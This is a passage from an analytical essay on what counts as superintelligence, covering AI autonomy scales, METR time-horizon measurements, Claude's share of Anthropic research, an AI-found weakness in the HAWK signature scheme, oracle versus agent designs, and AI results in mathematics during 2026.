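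The frontier model is the hard case because it is the only one of the three with any breadth. It is strongest in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. The Riemann hypothesis is a better example for their threshold, because mathematicians had worked on it since 1859, far longer than ten years. They had never worked on it as a coordinated group of tens of thousands, so this isn't quite the comparison that Genewein and colleagues describe, but it may be the closest anyone will get.

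On the grid of Morris and colleagues, success in mathematics does little to raise a model's general rating, which depends on its weaker tasks. For today's models, those include designing evaluations, judging arguments and learning from practice, and the general column requires the ability to learn. A general rating of Level 2 or 3 seems defensible for these models, which perform at Level 5 on a growing number of tasks. A more precise rating would depend on the rater's own list of tasks.

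The result of Chojecki's test would depend on how the tester groups tasks into families. With twenty families, 95% coverage allows one failure. If designing evaluations and judging arguments are separate families, the model has already failed two and can't pass. If the tester combines them into a single "judgment" family, the model has failed only one and can still pass if it succeeds at the other nineteen. In late 2026 it would almost certainly fail some of those too, such as the long coding tasks. But the grouping will matter more as models improve, because a system with few remaining weaknesses could pass or fail depending on whether the tester put them in the same family.

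Although Genewein and colleagues discard the obsolescence definition, it gives the clearest answer for the frontier model. People still improve the model's results, as they did in the work on the Riemann hypothesis and the Standard Model.

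## How much a system must do without human direction

People improve an AI system's results by restarting it when it gets stuck, suggesting a method, or telling it which problem to work on. A system that needs any of this help lacks some autonomy, which is how much a system does and decides without human direction. But getting unstuck, choosing a method, and choosing a problem are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

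The simplest kind of independence is endurance, the ability to work for a long time unaided. A thermostat can run for years without attention, but it decides almost nothing. A chess engine picks every move without being told how to win, but it can't choose which problem to work on. A biologist can, as when she drops a planned study because she has noticed something odd in her data. A machine that could only solve problems set by other people would seem to lack a kind of independence that she has.

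### Six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues pair their grid of performance and generality with a scale of autonomy, which describes how a person and a system divide the work.

| Level | Division of work | Example | Performance likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | a person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1, Tool | a person controls the task and automates routine parts | grammar checker | Competent narrow system |
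| 2, Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarizing documents | Expert narrow or Emerging general system |
| 3, Collaborator | person and AI agree on goals and tasks as equals | training with a chess program | Expert narrow or Competent general system |
| 4, Expert | the AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the work | scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert general system |
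| 5, Agent | the AI works fully autonomously | autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional general system or ASI |

On autonomy, "Levels of AGI" mainly argues that greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not determine how much people give a system. When cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may still drive by hand to teach a learner, to take a licence exam or for fun. Similarly, the owner of a superintelligent system could use it just as a Consultant, which acts only when a person calls on it. A low level of autonomy is therefore weak evidence of low ability.

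A high level of autonomy is also weak evidence of high ability, because anyone can give a bad program full control of a bank account. Morris and colleagues mean that each level becomes sensible once a system performs well enough, though a weaker system could be given the same autonomy. At Level 5, which is full autonomy, they also assume that the system acts as people would want without constant oversight and consults them when necessary.

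The scale combines how long a system can work alone, whether it chooses its methods and whether it chooses its problem, so some systems are hard to place. Protein folding appears at Level 4, but AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from a sequence it is given. A biologist chooses the protein and decides what to do with the prediction, which seems closer to Level 2. A coding agent that works alone on a bug for two days is close to Level 5 during that time, but it started only because someone assigned it the bug.

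Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also treats autonomy as a separate dimension, alongside generality and intelligence. A system may be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a small area. His "full" AGI combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. He recommends building "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three at that level. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he said that existing systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something".

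Aguirre makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, while Morris and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system. But Aguirre doesn't clearly make it part of the definition of superintelligence. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the same essay, *Keep the Future Human*, defines superintelligence by performance alone, as a system that far surpasses human ability in all domains and outperforms collective human expertise.

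### Time horizons

The best-known measurement in this area is METR's time horizon, here at a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

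P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 1/2 whatever the value of b. Suppose that h is eight hours and b is 1. The model then has a one in three chance at a 16-hour task and an 80% chance at a two-hour task. An employer who needs 80% reliability would say that this model can do two hours of work, not eight.

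The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how much connected work a task requires. It doesn't measure how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and a model that solves a thousand separate one-hour problems has still only done one-hour tasks. Because the agent has to work out how to complete each task, the time horizon gives some evidence about endurance and choice of means. It doesn't test choice of problem, because METR writes the task and decides what counts as success.

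Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. That month, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it added much longer tasks for its November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

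At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 20 months, and ten working years in 32 months. The reliability of this projection depends on the quality of the estimates of long horizons.

The human times are one weak point, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in January's suite that were at least eight hours long and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but it could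 also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may also not represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty increases steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters more for the history of the trend than for current models, because the relationship is close to steady for longer tasks.

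A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which probably explains part of the gap that Naam found between benchmark horizons and those inside companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

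### The share of AI research that Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure autonomy in real work, where people can also let AI decide what to do next. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

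The word "led" needs care, and Campbell (2026) sensibly puts it in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic had its own models rate Claude's role in the work. "Lead" was a rating below full autonomy, and none of the work was rated fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). People still supervised the work that Claude led, an arrangement that corresponds roughly to Level 4 on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

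Claude models were in effect grading Claude, and they might be too generous or miss things. If two researchers choose a project over lunch and Claude does everything afterwards, a rater given only the written record could easily classify the project as led by Claude. Any such percentage also depends on whether it counts jobs or hours. If Claude leads ninety one-hour jobs and people lead ten hundred-hour jobs, Claude leads 90% of the jobs but only 8% of the hours.

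A rough calculation suggests that the 26% isn't all of Claude's contribution. If people did as much as before and Claude's 26% came on top, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times the old level. That is well below the twofold speed-up that METR estimated and attributed mostly to AI. If both estimates are right, Claude must also be speeding up the work that people lead. But METR's range starts at 1.3, so the two are just compatible even if Claude doesn't speed up that work.

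*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast is based on six months of one company's self-assessment, although the growth since February makes it easy to believe. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* argues that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the automation of AI research, partly because almost all of it comes from what companies choose to release. Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check these figures would help.

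### Who did what in the attack on HAWK

A single well-documented discovery can show how people and a model share decisions. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute.

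HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker sees two descriptions of the same lattice and has to find the transformation that turns one into the other, which is extremely hard. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the problem much easier. According to *60小时击穿后量子密码*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry until Mythos Preview found one.

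The attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small test version, from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. A 96-core server can now recover the key in 3 hours 42 minutes. The full-size versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their old security, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. PostQuantum.com later reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) contrasts this attack, which exploits a flaw in the mathematics, with the model's earlier successes against cryptographic software, which exploited programmers' mistakes.

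Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) describes the research as largely the AI's, with people responsible for direction and verification. So the model could work on a problem for a long time, and it found the decisive method. But people had chosen the problem, since NIST's competition exists to invite attacks on the candidates. They had also proved the theorem that made the symmetry worth looking for, and they spent nearly a month checking the result, roughly ten times as long as the model took to find it.

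The headline in 华尔街见闻 says the AI rewrote cryptography alone, but the article contradicts this. That doesn't mean the model couldn't have done the rest, since nobody asked it to pick a target from all of cryptography or to work without the theorem. The Riemann proof had a similar division of labour, with a mathematician guiding the approach until near the end.

For a stronger demonstration, researchers could ask a system to find the most important weakness it can in any published scheme, without hints. If it found a serious flaw in a scheme that nobody had suspected was weak, it would have chosen the problem as well as the method.

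### Whether a superintelligence could only answer questions

All of this assumes that autonomy matters for superintelligence, which some researchers deny. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed one form a superintelligence could take, an oracle that answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a related design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty.

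Suppose two theories of a disease fit the data, and the system gives one a probability of 70% and the other 30%. The first implies a 90% chance that a drug will work, and the second a 20% chance. The drug's overall chance of working is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The system has no goal that depends on whether anyone takes the drug. If its theories and probabilities were far better than those of any group of experts, it would be hard to deny that it was more intelligent than they were.

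One objection is that answering is a kind of acting, because a system working on a hard question has to decide what to calculate first, which approach to abandon and when to stop. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems able to make such choices, and to choose which data to gather, will outperform systems that can't. This seems right, but it shows only that a good oracle needs to plan its own thinking. A mathematician who spends a year on a proof makes thousands of such choices but affects the world only by writing down the result.

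The objection is stronger when an answer affects what it describes. If depositors trust the oracle, predicting that a bank will fail may cause a run that makes it fail, while predicting that it will survive may keep them calm enough that it does. Since either answer would be correct, the system can't use accuracy to choose between them, and its choice affects what happens to the bank. An oracle could avoid this by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. That answer would be less useful, but the system would be no less intelligent.

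Discovery is a more serious difficulty, because some facts can't be deduced from what is already known, however well a system reasons. Finding them takes new measurements, and it matters who chooses those. Suppose a material stops superconducting at one of 1,024 equally likely temperatures. A researcher who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten measurements to find it, while one who has to accept measurements at random temperatures would typically need hundreds. The advantage comes entirely from using earlier results to choose each measurement, and it grows with the number of possible temperatures.

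A system that answers any question but never asks one is an extreme case for comparing the two sides. A user could ask it "Which measurement should I make next?" or "What is the most important problem you could help me solve?" and get the ten measurements, or even a choice of problem. Someone could also connect the system to an agent scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next command. This could turn the oracle into an agent in an afternoon, so the difference between them is mostly in how people use the system.

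No system could answer every question without gathering new evidence. If the existing data fit two untested drugs equally well, the system can't know which one works better. It can recommend a trial, but then it is seeking evidence through its user. If it isn't allowed to do that, ordinary doctors with a hospital will eventually know more than it does. A system that never sought new evidence could therefore be superintelligent in mathematics but not in medicine.

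Relaying questions and answers through a person also takes time. If a project needs a hundred experiments of one day each, and a person takes two more days each time to read the answer and ask again, the project lasts 300 days instead of 100. Under a definition with a time limit, such as the one-tenth rule of Genewein and colleagues, the same model could fail as an oracle but pass as an agent.

It seems reasonable, then, to require a superintelligent system to be able to choose good problems, plan, and design experiments, but not to require it to start without being asked. Aguirre would disagree, since he thinks superhuman general AI would by its nature have goals and agency. He may be right about the systems companies are trying to build. But if the definition of superintelligence required agency, a company could make a system less intelligent just by switching off its internet connection.

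Current models lack the ability to work well without human direction. Newsroom America reports that they failed when they tried to design useful evaluations. They were already free to act on their own initiative but did so poorly, so permission to do more alone wouldn't have helped.

### Self-improvement as a requirement or a route

Genewein and colleagues separate superintelligence from self-improvement, two ideas that Good's argument connects so closely that they can look like one. They list recursive improvement as one of four possible paths from AGI to ASI, along with building larger systems, finding new AI methods, and combining many agents into collectives. Aguirre's chapter likewise mentions self-improvement among the structural advantages of AI, not in its definition of superintelligence.

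Self-improvement alone doesn't make a system superintelligent. Today's models aren't superintelligent, yet Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI models already help to make better training data for their successors, and Claude already leads part of the research that produces the next Claude.

Self-improvement doesn't seem necessary either. Suppose a company trained an enormous model by existing methods and never changed its weights afterward, and the model outperformed whole fields of experts at virtually everything. It would be odd not to call the model superintelligent because it had stopped improving, as Chojecki's scale would. The model could very probably design better AI systems, since AI research is one of the tasks at which it would outperform people, but its owner could decide not to use that ability.

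Self-improvement could be an extremely fast route to superintelligence. If ability took twelve months to double, then six, then three, and so on, any number of doublings would take less than 24 months in total. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No physical process can follow it forever, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow it at some point, though nobody knows when. Anthropic describes a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If each test of a new design needed a month of a large data center, even a brilliant researcher would have to wait for the results. A superintelligent system could exist for some time without an intelligence explosion, so the absence of an explosion wouldn't show that nobody had built such a system.

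A system needs to learn as it works, which is a more modest requirement than improving its own design. A field of experts that works on one problem for ten years makes thousands of discoveries and builds on them. To compete with that field, a system has to retain its own discoveries, whether in its weights or in notes that it can find and use a year later.

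## Forming concepts that humans have not formed

A system that keeps everything it discovers might still discover only the kinds of things people already know how to look for. Frontier models hold more facts than any person, and they can look up or measure many of the facts they lack. It is much less clear whether they can form basic concepts that nobody has had before, as people once did with force and energy.

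### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three ways of arriving at a new idea. One, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, physicists in the early twentieth century pictured the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus.

Exploratory creativity means finding something that accepted rules allow but nobody has seen. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table had a gap below aluminium, and in 1871 he predicted that an element with an atomic weight of about 68 would fill it. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, whose weight is just under 70.

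Transformative creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's structure for benzene. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms link up in open chains. A chain of six carbons with single bonds holds fourteen hydrogen atoms, but benzene's six carbons hold only six. In 1865 Kekulé proposed that the chain closes into a ring. His proposal opened up a branch of chemistry.

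A new basic concept may require more than dropping an assumption. Kekulé did that, but he still thought in terms of atoms and bonds. Michael Faraday, who knew little mathematics, studied the patterns that iron filings make around a magnet and came to think of magnetism as something spread through the surrounding space. The mechanics of his day had no existing concepts that he could have combined to form this idea of a field.

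A rough test for a new concept is whether it saves more effort than it takes to define. Suppose a concept takes 500 words to define and shortens a hundred explanations from 50 words each to 10. The total falls from 5,000 words to 1,500, including the definition. A clever trick that solves only one problem doesn't produce this kind of saving.

AlphaGo's move 37, the most famous creative act by a machine, is hard to classify. AlphaGo played it in March 2016, in the second game of its Go match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's, a move called a shoulder hit. Professionals thought that a shoulder hit so far from the edge gave away too much territory, but AlphaGo won the game. Its network, which had first trained on human games, put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000.

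Move 37 was exploratory under the rules of Go, since it had always been legal, but it looks transformative compared with how professionals played, because it broke a rule of thumb they had taken for granted. It didn't require a basic concept that Go players lacked, though. They already had a name for the shoulder hit and soon began to explain why this one worked.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues include an "abstraction barrier" among the possible obstacles to superintelligence. This is the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can't form basic concepts that humans lack. They credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

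1. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts and symbols.
2. The models absorb and recombine these concepts very well, but they have no mechanism for forming a basic one, such as force or causality, from scratch.
3. A system that did form new basic concepts would have to draw them from raw data and check them against the physical world.
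4. A system confined to human concepts could surpass people only in speed and memory, so a single one may stall near the human level.

If this is right, AI models' rapid progress on exams and benchmarks is a poor guide to what comes next. People wrote those tests, with answers that people can check, so a model can master all of them using only concepts that humans already have.

Lerchner goes further and argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. On that view, a robot with cameras and hands couldn't discover them either unless it also had experiences. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that learning by interacting with the world might make such discoveries possible.

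They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to what people knew before Newton and the industrial age. They think it highly unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person could have done it either. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and in the 228 years between them many people added concepts and measurements. The imaginary model would lack the measurements too, so its failure wouldn't show whether it needed new concepts or new measurements. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler and Galileo to Newton. Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind with models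 whose knowledge stops at a past date.

### Whether models can only recombine

The claim that models learn mainly from human writing is becoming less true. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more. This kind of training can reward reasoning that no person has written down. But people still set most of the tasks in human terms and decide what counts as success.

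Learning from other people's concepts doesn't prevent a mind from adding to them, as Newton did after learning from Euclid, Kepler and Descartes. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that models can recombine concepts but can't form new ones.

In mathematics, it is hard to distinguish forming a new concept from recombining existing ones. The derivative is a limit of ratios, and a limit is defined by inequalities between numbers. Every definition in the proof assistant Lean likewise expands into earlier ones, down to a few basic notions. So recombination can in principle produce any concept mathematicians can define.

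There are far too many combinations of known notions to check them all. With 1,000 notions, there are 10^15 ways to string five together. A computer that checked a million a second would need about 32 years, and for strings of ten it would need more than two million times the age of the universe. Forming a mathematical concept largely means knowing which combinations deserve a name, and Lerchner's argument doesn't show that a model can't acquire that judgment.

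AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is the usual example of a machine that can form concepts without getting them from people. It learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position as input, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and find better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search favored and the results of the games. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player, and researchers later extracted chess concepts from it that grandmasters could learn.

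This seems to refute any claim that useful abstractions can come only from human examples. But AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, because the rules of chess determine what each move does. Nobody has a complete set of rules for cells or economies. Lerchner could also reply that people had already defined the symbols, 64 squares and six kinds of piece, so AlphaZero never had to derive them from physical reality.

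Image networks offer a partial answer to that reply. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network on ten million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cat faces. The network had abstracted a category from raw pixels, presumably without experiencing anything, which counts against the strong form of Lerchner's claim. However, people already had the concept of a cat, and they had chosen what to film.

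The mathematician Peter Sarnak doubts that AlphaZero's way of learning would work in mathematics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes a test he proposed, in which an AI prover with no outside data or theory would be shown the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it and asked whether the conjecture is true.

Sarnak chose a difficult case. The conjecture concerns the whole numbers that appear when one multiplies out

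x(1 − x)^24 (1 − x²)^24 (1 − x³)^24 …

The result begins x − 24x² + 252x³. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime p, the size of the number in front of x^p is at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the limit is about 90, and the actual size is 24. Checking this case takes only simple arithmetic, but Pierre Deligne's proof for all primes, completed in the 1970s, relied on a large theory of geometry that doesn't appear in the question.

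Sarnak expects a prover to fail this test, and to fail on most theorems whose proofs depend on such theories. He thinks it will extend existing theories much as Stockfish extends human chess theory. The proofs of 2026 don't show whether he is right, because the models that found them had read the modern literature. His test is also extremely strict, since Ramanujan had books and still couldn't prove the conjecture. A machine could fail it and be no worse at forming concepts than Ramanujan was.

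Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if every individual model stalls near the human level, a large enough group of them could still become superintelligent. This is plausible for the many tasks that the group can complete with human concepts, but less convincing for tasks that need a new concept. If no member can form that concept, adding more identical members may not help.

However, concepts sometimes take shape across a group. In the 1840s, several people, including a physician and a brewer, arrived at parts of the modern idea of energy, but others had to make the connection between their work. The original contributors had different training and worked on different problems. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of language models can gain from working together when the models are nearly identical.

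### How experiments limit the pace

A system that could form new physical concepts would still have to find out which ones are right. It could propose laws of physics or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but chemical reactions would still take time, heavy objects can't move arbitrarily fast, and nobody can simulate an organism or the weather precisely for long. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck". If progress depends on new concepts, intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science advances.

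The size of this effect depends on how much of a project consists of waiting. If experiments take up a share e of the time and a machine does everything else s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would speed up a project only 3.3 times if experiments take 30% of the project's time. If they take 10%, the speedup is 9.9 times, just short of the tenfold standard in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise that speedup only to ten times.

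A better thinker might need fewer experiments, could run more of them at once, or might need no new ones. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by an amount now put at about 43 seconds of arc per century. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the discrepancy from his new theory, and his result matched the observations. The concept of curved spacetime passed its first serious test on data that was already decades old. Archives of telescope images and genome sequences may well hold material for other new concepts, and a machine could examine all of them.

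Some questions will stay slow to answer. For example, a trial to find out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes at least five years.

Mathematical proofs don't require physical experiments, so slow experiments wouldn't explain why models failed to form new concepts in mathematics. If models did form them, that would show that new concepts don't always have to come from the physical world.

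### The mathematics of 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

For the abstraction barrier, how AI solves problems matters more than how many it solves, and the first thing to check is whether a solution is a counterexample. A single counterexample refutes a general conjecture, and a fast, well-read machine might find one by trying a huge number of possibilities, without forming any new concept. Gamburd reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers took roughly this view of AI's successes in August. That month, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest successes were still answers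 to problems posed by Paul Erdős, whose questions are often short and need little theory to state.

By December this description no longer fit. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports nearly the same share, 78 of 372 (21%), for the papers on open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement by argument.

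General proofs can also be made entirely from old ideas, so this rules out one explanation but doesn't show that the models formed new concepts. A list of open problems is also limited to questions people have been able to ask, so it can't include any that depend on a concept humans lack. A system could solve all 100 without forming such a concept.

The failures might be more informative. OpenAI's model produced results on roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems it attempted. If most of the remaining problems needed new theories, that would be evidence for the abstraction barrier. But they may just be harder in ordinary ways, or need more computing than the roughly three hours a typical result took.

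### Old tricks and new tools

Gowers has proposed that something better than search should produce proofs with methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". A proof checker can't apply this standard, so applying it requires asking mathematicians what they found in the proofs.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes how OpenAI's solutions to two of the problems use a favourite trick of his. The trick replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The solutions also use papers by him and others that rely on the trick. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says that the two problems could hardly be further apart. This is an example of combinational creativity, because the solutions apply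 an existing tool to problems where Sauer had not thought to use it.

The most striking number-theory result in the October release is similar. It showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are spread out, never have a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded them from a strip of any fixed width. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, had not imagined that anyone would prove this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis, as happened the following month. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that remain after removing multiples of certain primes, but it presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

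Another proof in the release changes the approach more. In 1970 mathematicians proved that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To extend this result to fractions, mathematicians had looked for a certain type of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but never found one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula. It relies on two other new theorems in the release, so the model was building on its own results, as mathematicians do when they develop a theory. This is at least a small step toward something Sarnak expects provers will be unable to do.

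Aaronson (2026) is more generous in *The Mathocalypse*, referring to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, though he notes that people still have to understand them. But a clever new idea can be much less than a new basic concept, and it can take a long time to tell the two apart. Évariste Galois wrote down the central ideas of group theory by 1832, and mathematicians needed decades to see how much of mathematics those ideas would reorganize. If one of the October papers contained a comparable idea, few people would know it by December.

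### Local smoothing

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is about how waves focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated at one moment, as when ripples from a circular rim meet in the middle of a pond. Roughly, the conjecture is that such focusing can't last, so the wave is much less concentrated on average over time than at its peak. For example, if the strength of the focusing is 100 for a hundredth of a second and 1 for the rest of that second, the average over the second is only about 2.

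A proof of local smoothing also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a needle in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI obtained a proof of local smoothing in every dimension, and a Lean version followed the next day.

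The key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement. A solver introduces an auxiliary equation, which the problem doesn't mention, because it is easier to control. Guth, Wang and Zhang had instead broken waves into narrow packets and studied how the packets' paths can overlap, so the new proof seems to do more than extend theirs to higher dimensions.

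Whether the equation is a new concept depends on how widely it applies. Mathematicians have used auxiliary equations for centuries, much as schoolchildren add an extra line to a geometry diagram, so constructing one is a familiar technique. If this one simplifies many arguments about waves, it would pass the test of being useful enough to justify its definition, but if it works only for local smoothing, it is just an ingenious device. The account of its importance also comes from OpenAI, and a judgment from specialists who had worked on the problem would be stronger evidence.

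### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Repeatedly dividing large matrices into four blocks and applying his method at each level lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later work lowered it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2, since merely writing down the answer takes n² steps.

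In October, OpenAI's model found a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4. On 24 November it added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper containing the proof. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion, n^2.37 is about three billion, n^(9/4) is one billion and n² is 100 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a lower exponent is useless in practice.

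We have unusually good evidence that the faster method is more than a refinement of the old approach. Most improvements since the late 1980s came from increasingly elaborate analyses of one construction, devised by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2015), Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of this approach cannot achieve an exponent below 2.3078. An exponent of 2.25 is well below that limit, so the model must have used a method outside that class, though it could still have combined other known tools to do so.

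By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had already explained the method to other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, which includes an explicit version of the algorithm. This speed is weak evidence that the method fits concepts specialists already had. An idea foreign to them would probably have taken longer to explain, though some of the best new concepts are easy to grasp once somebody has found them.

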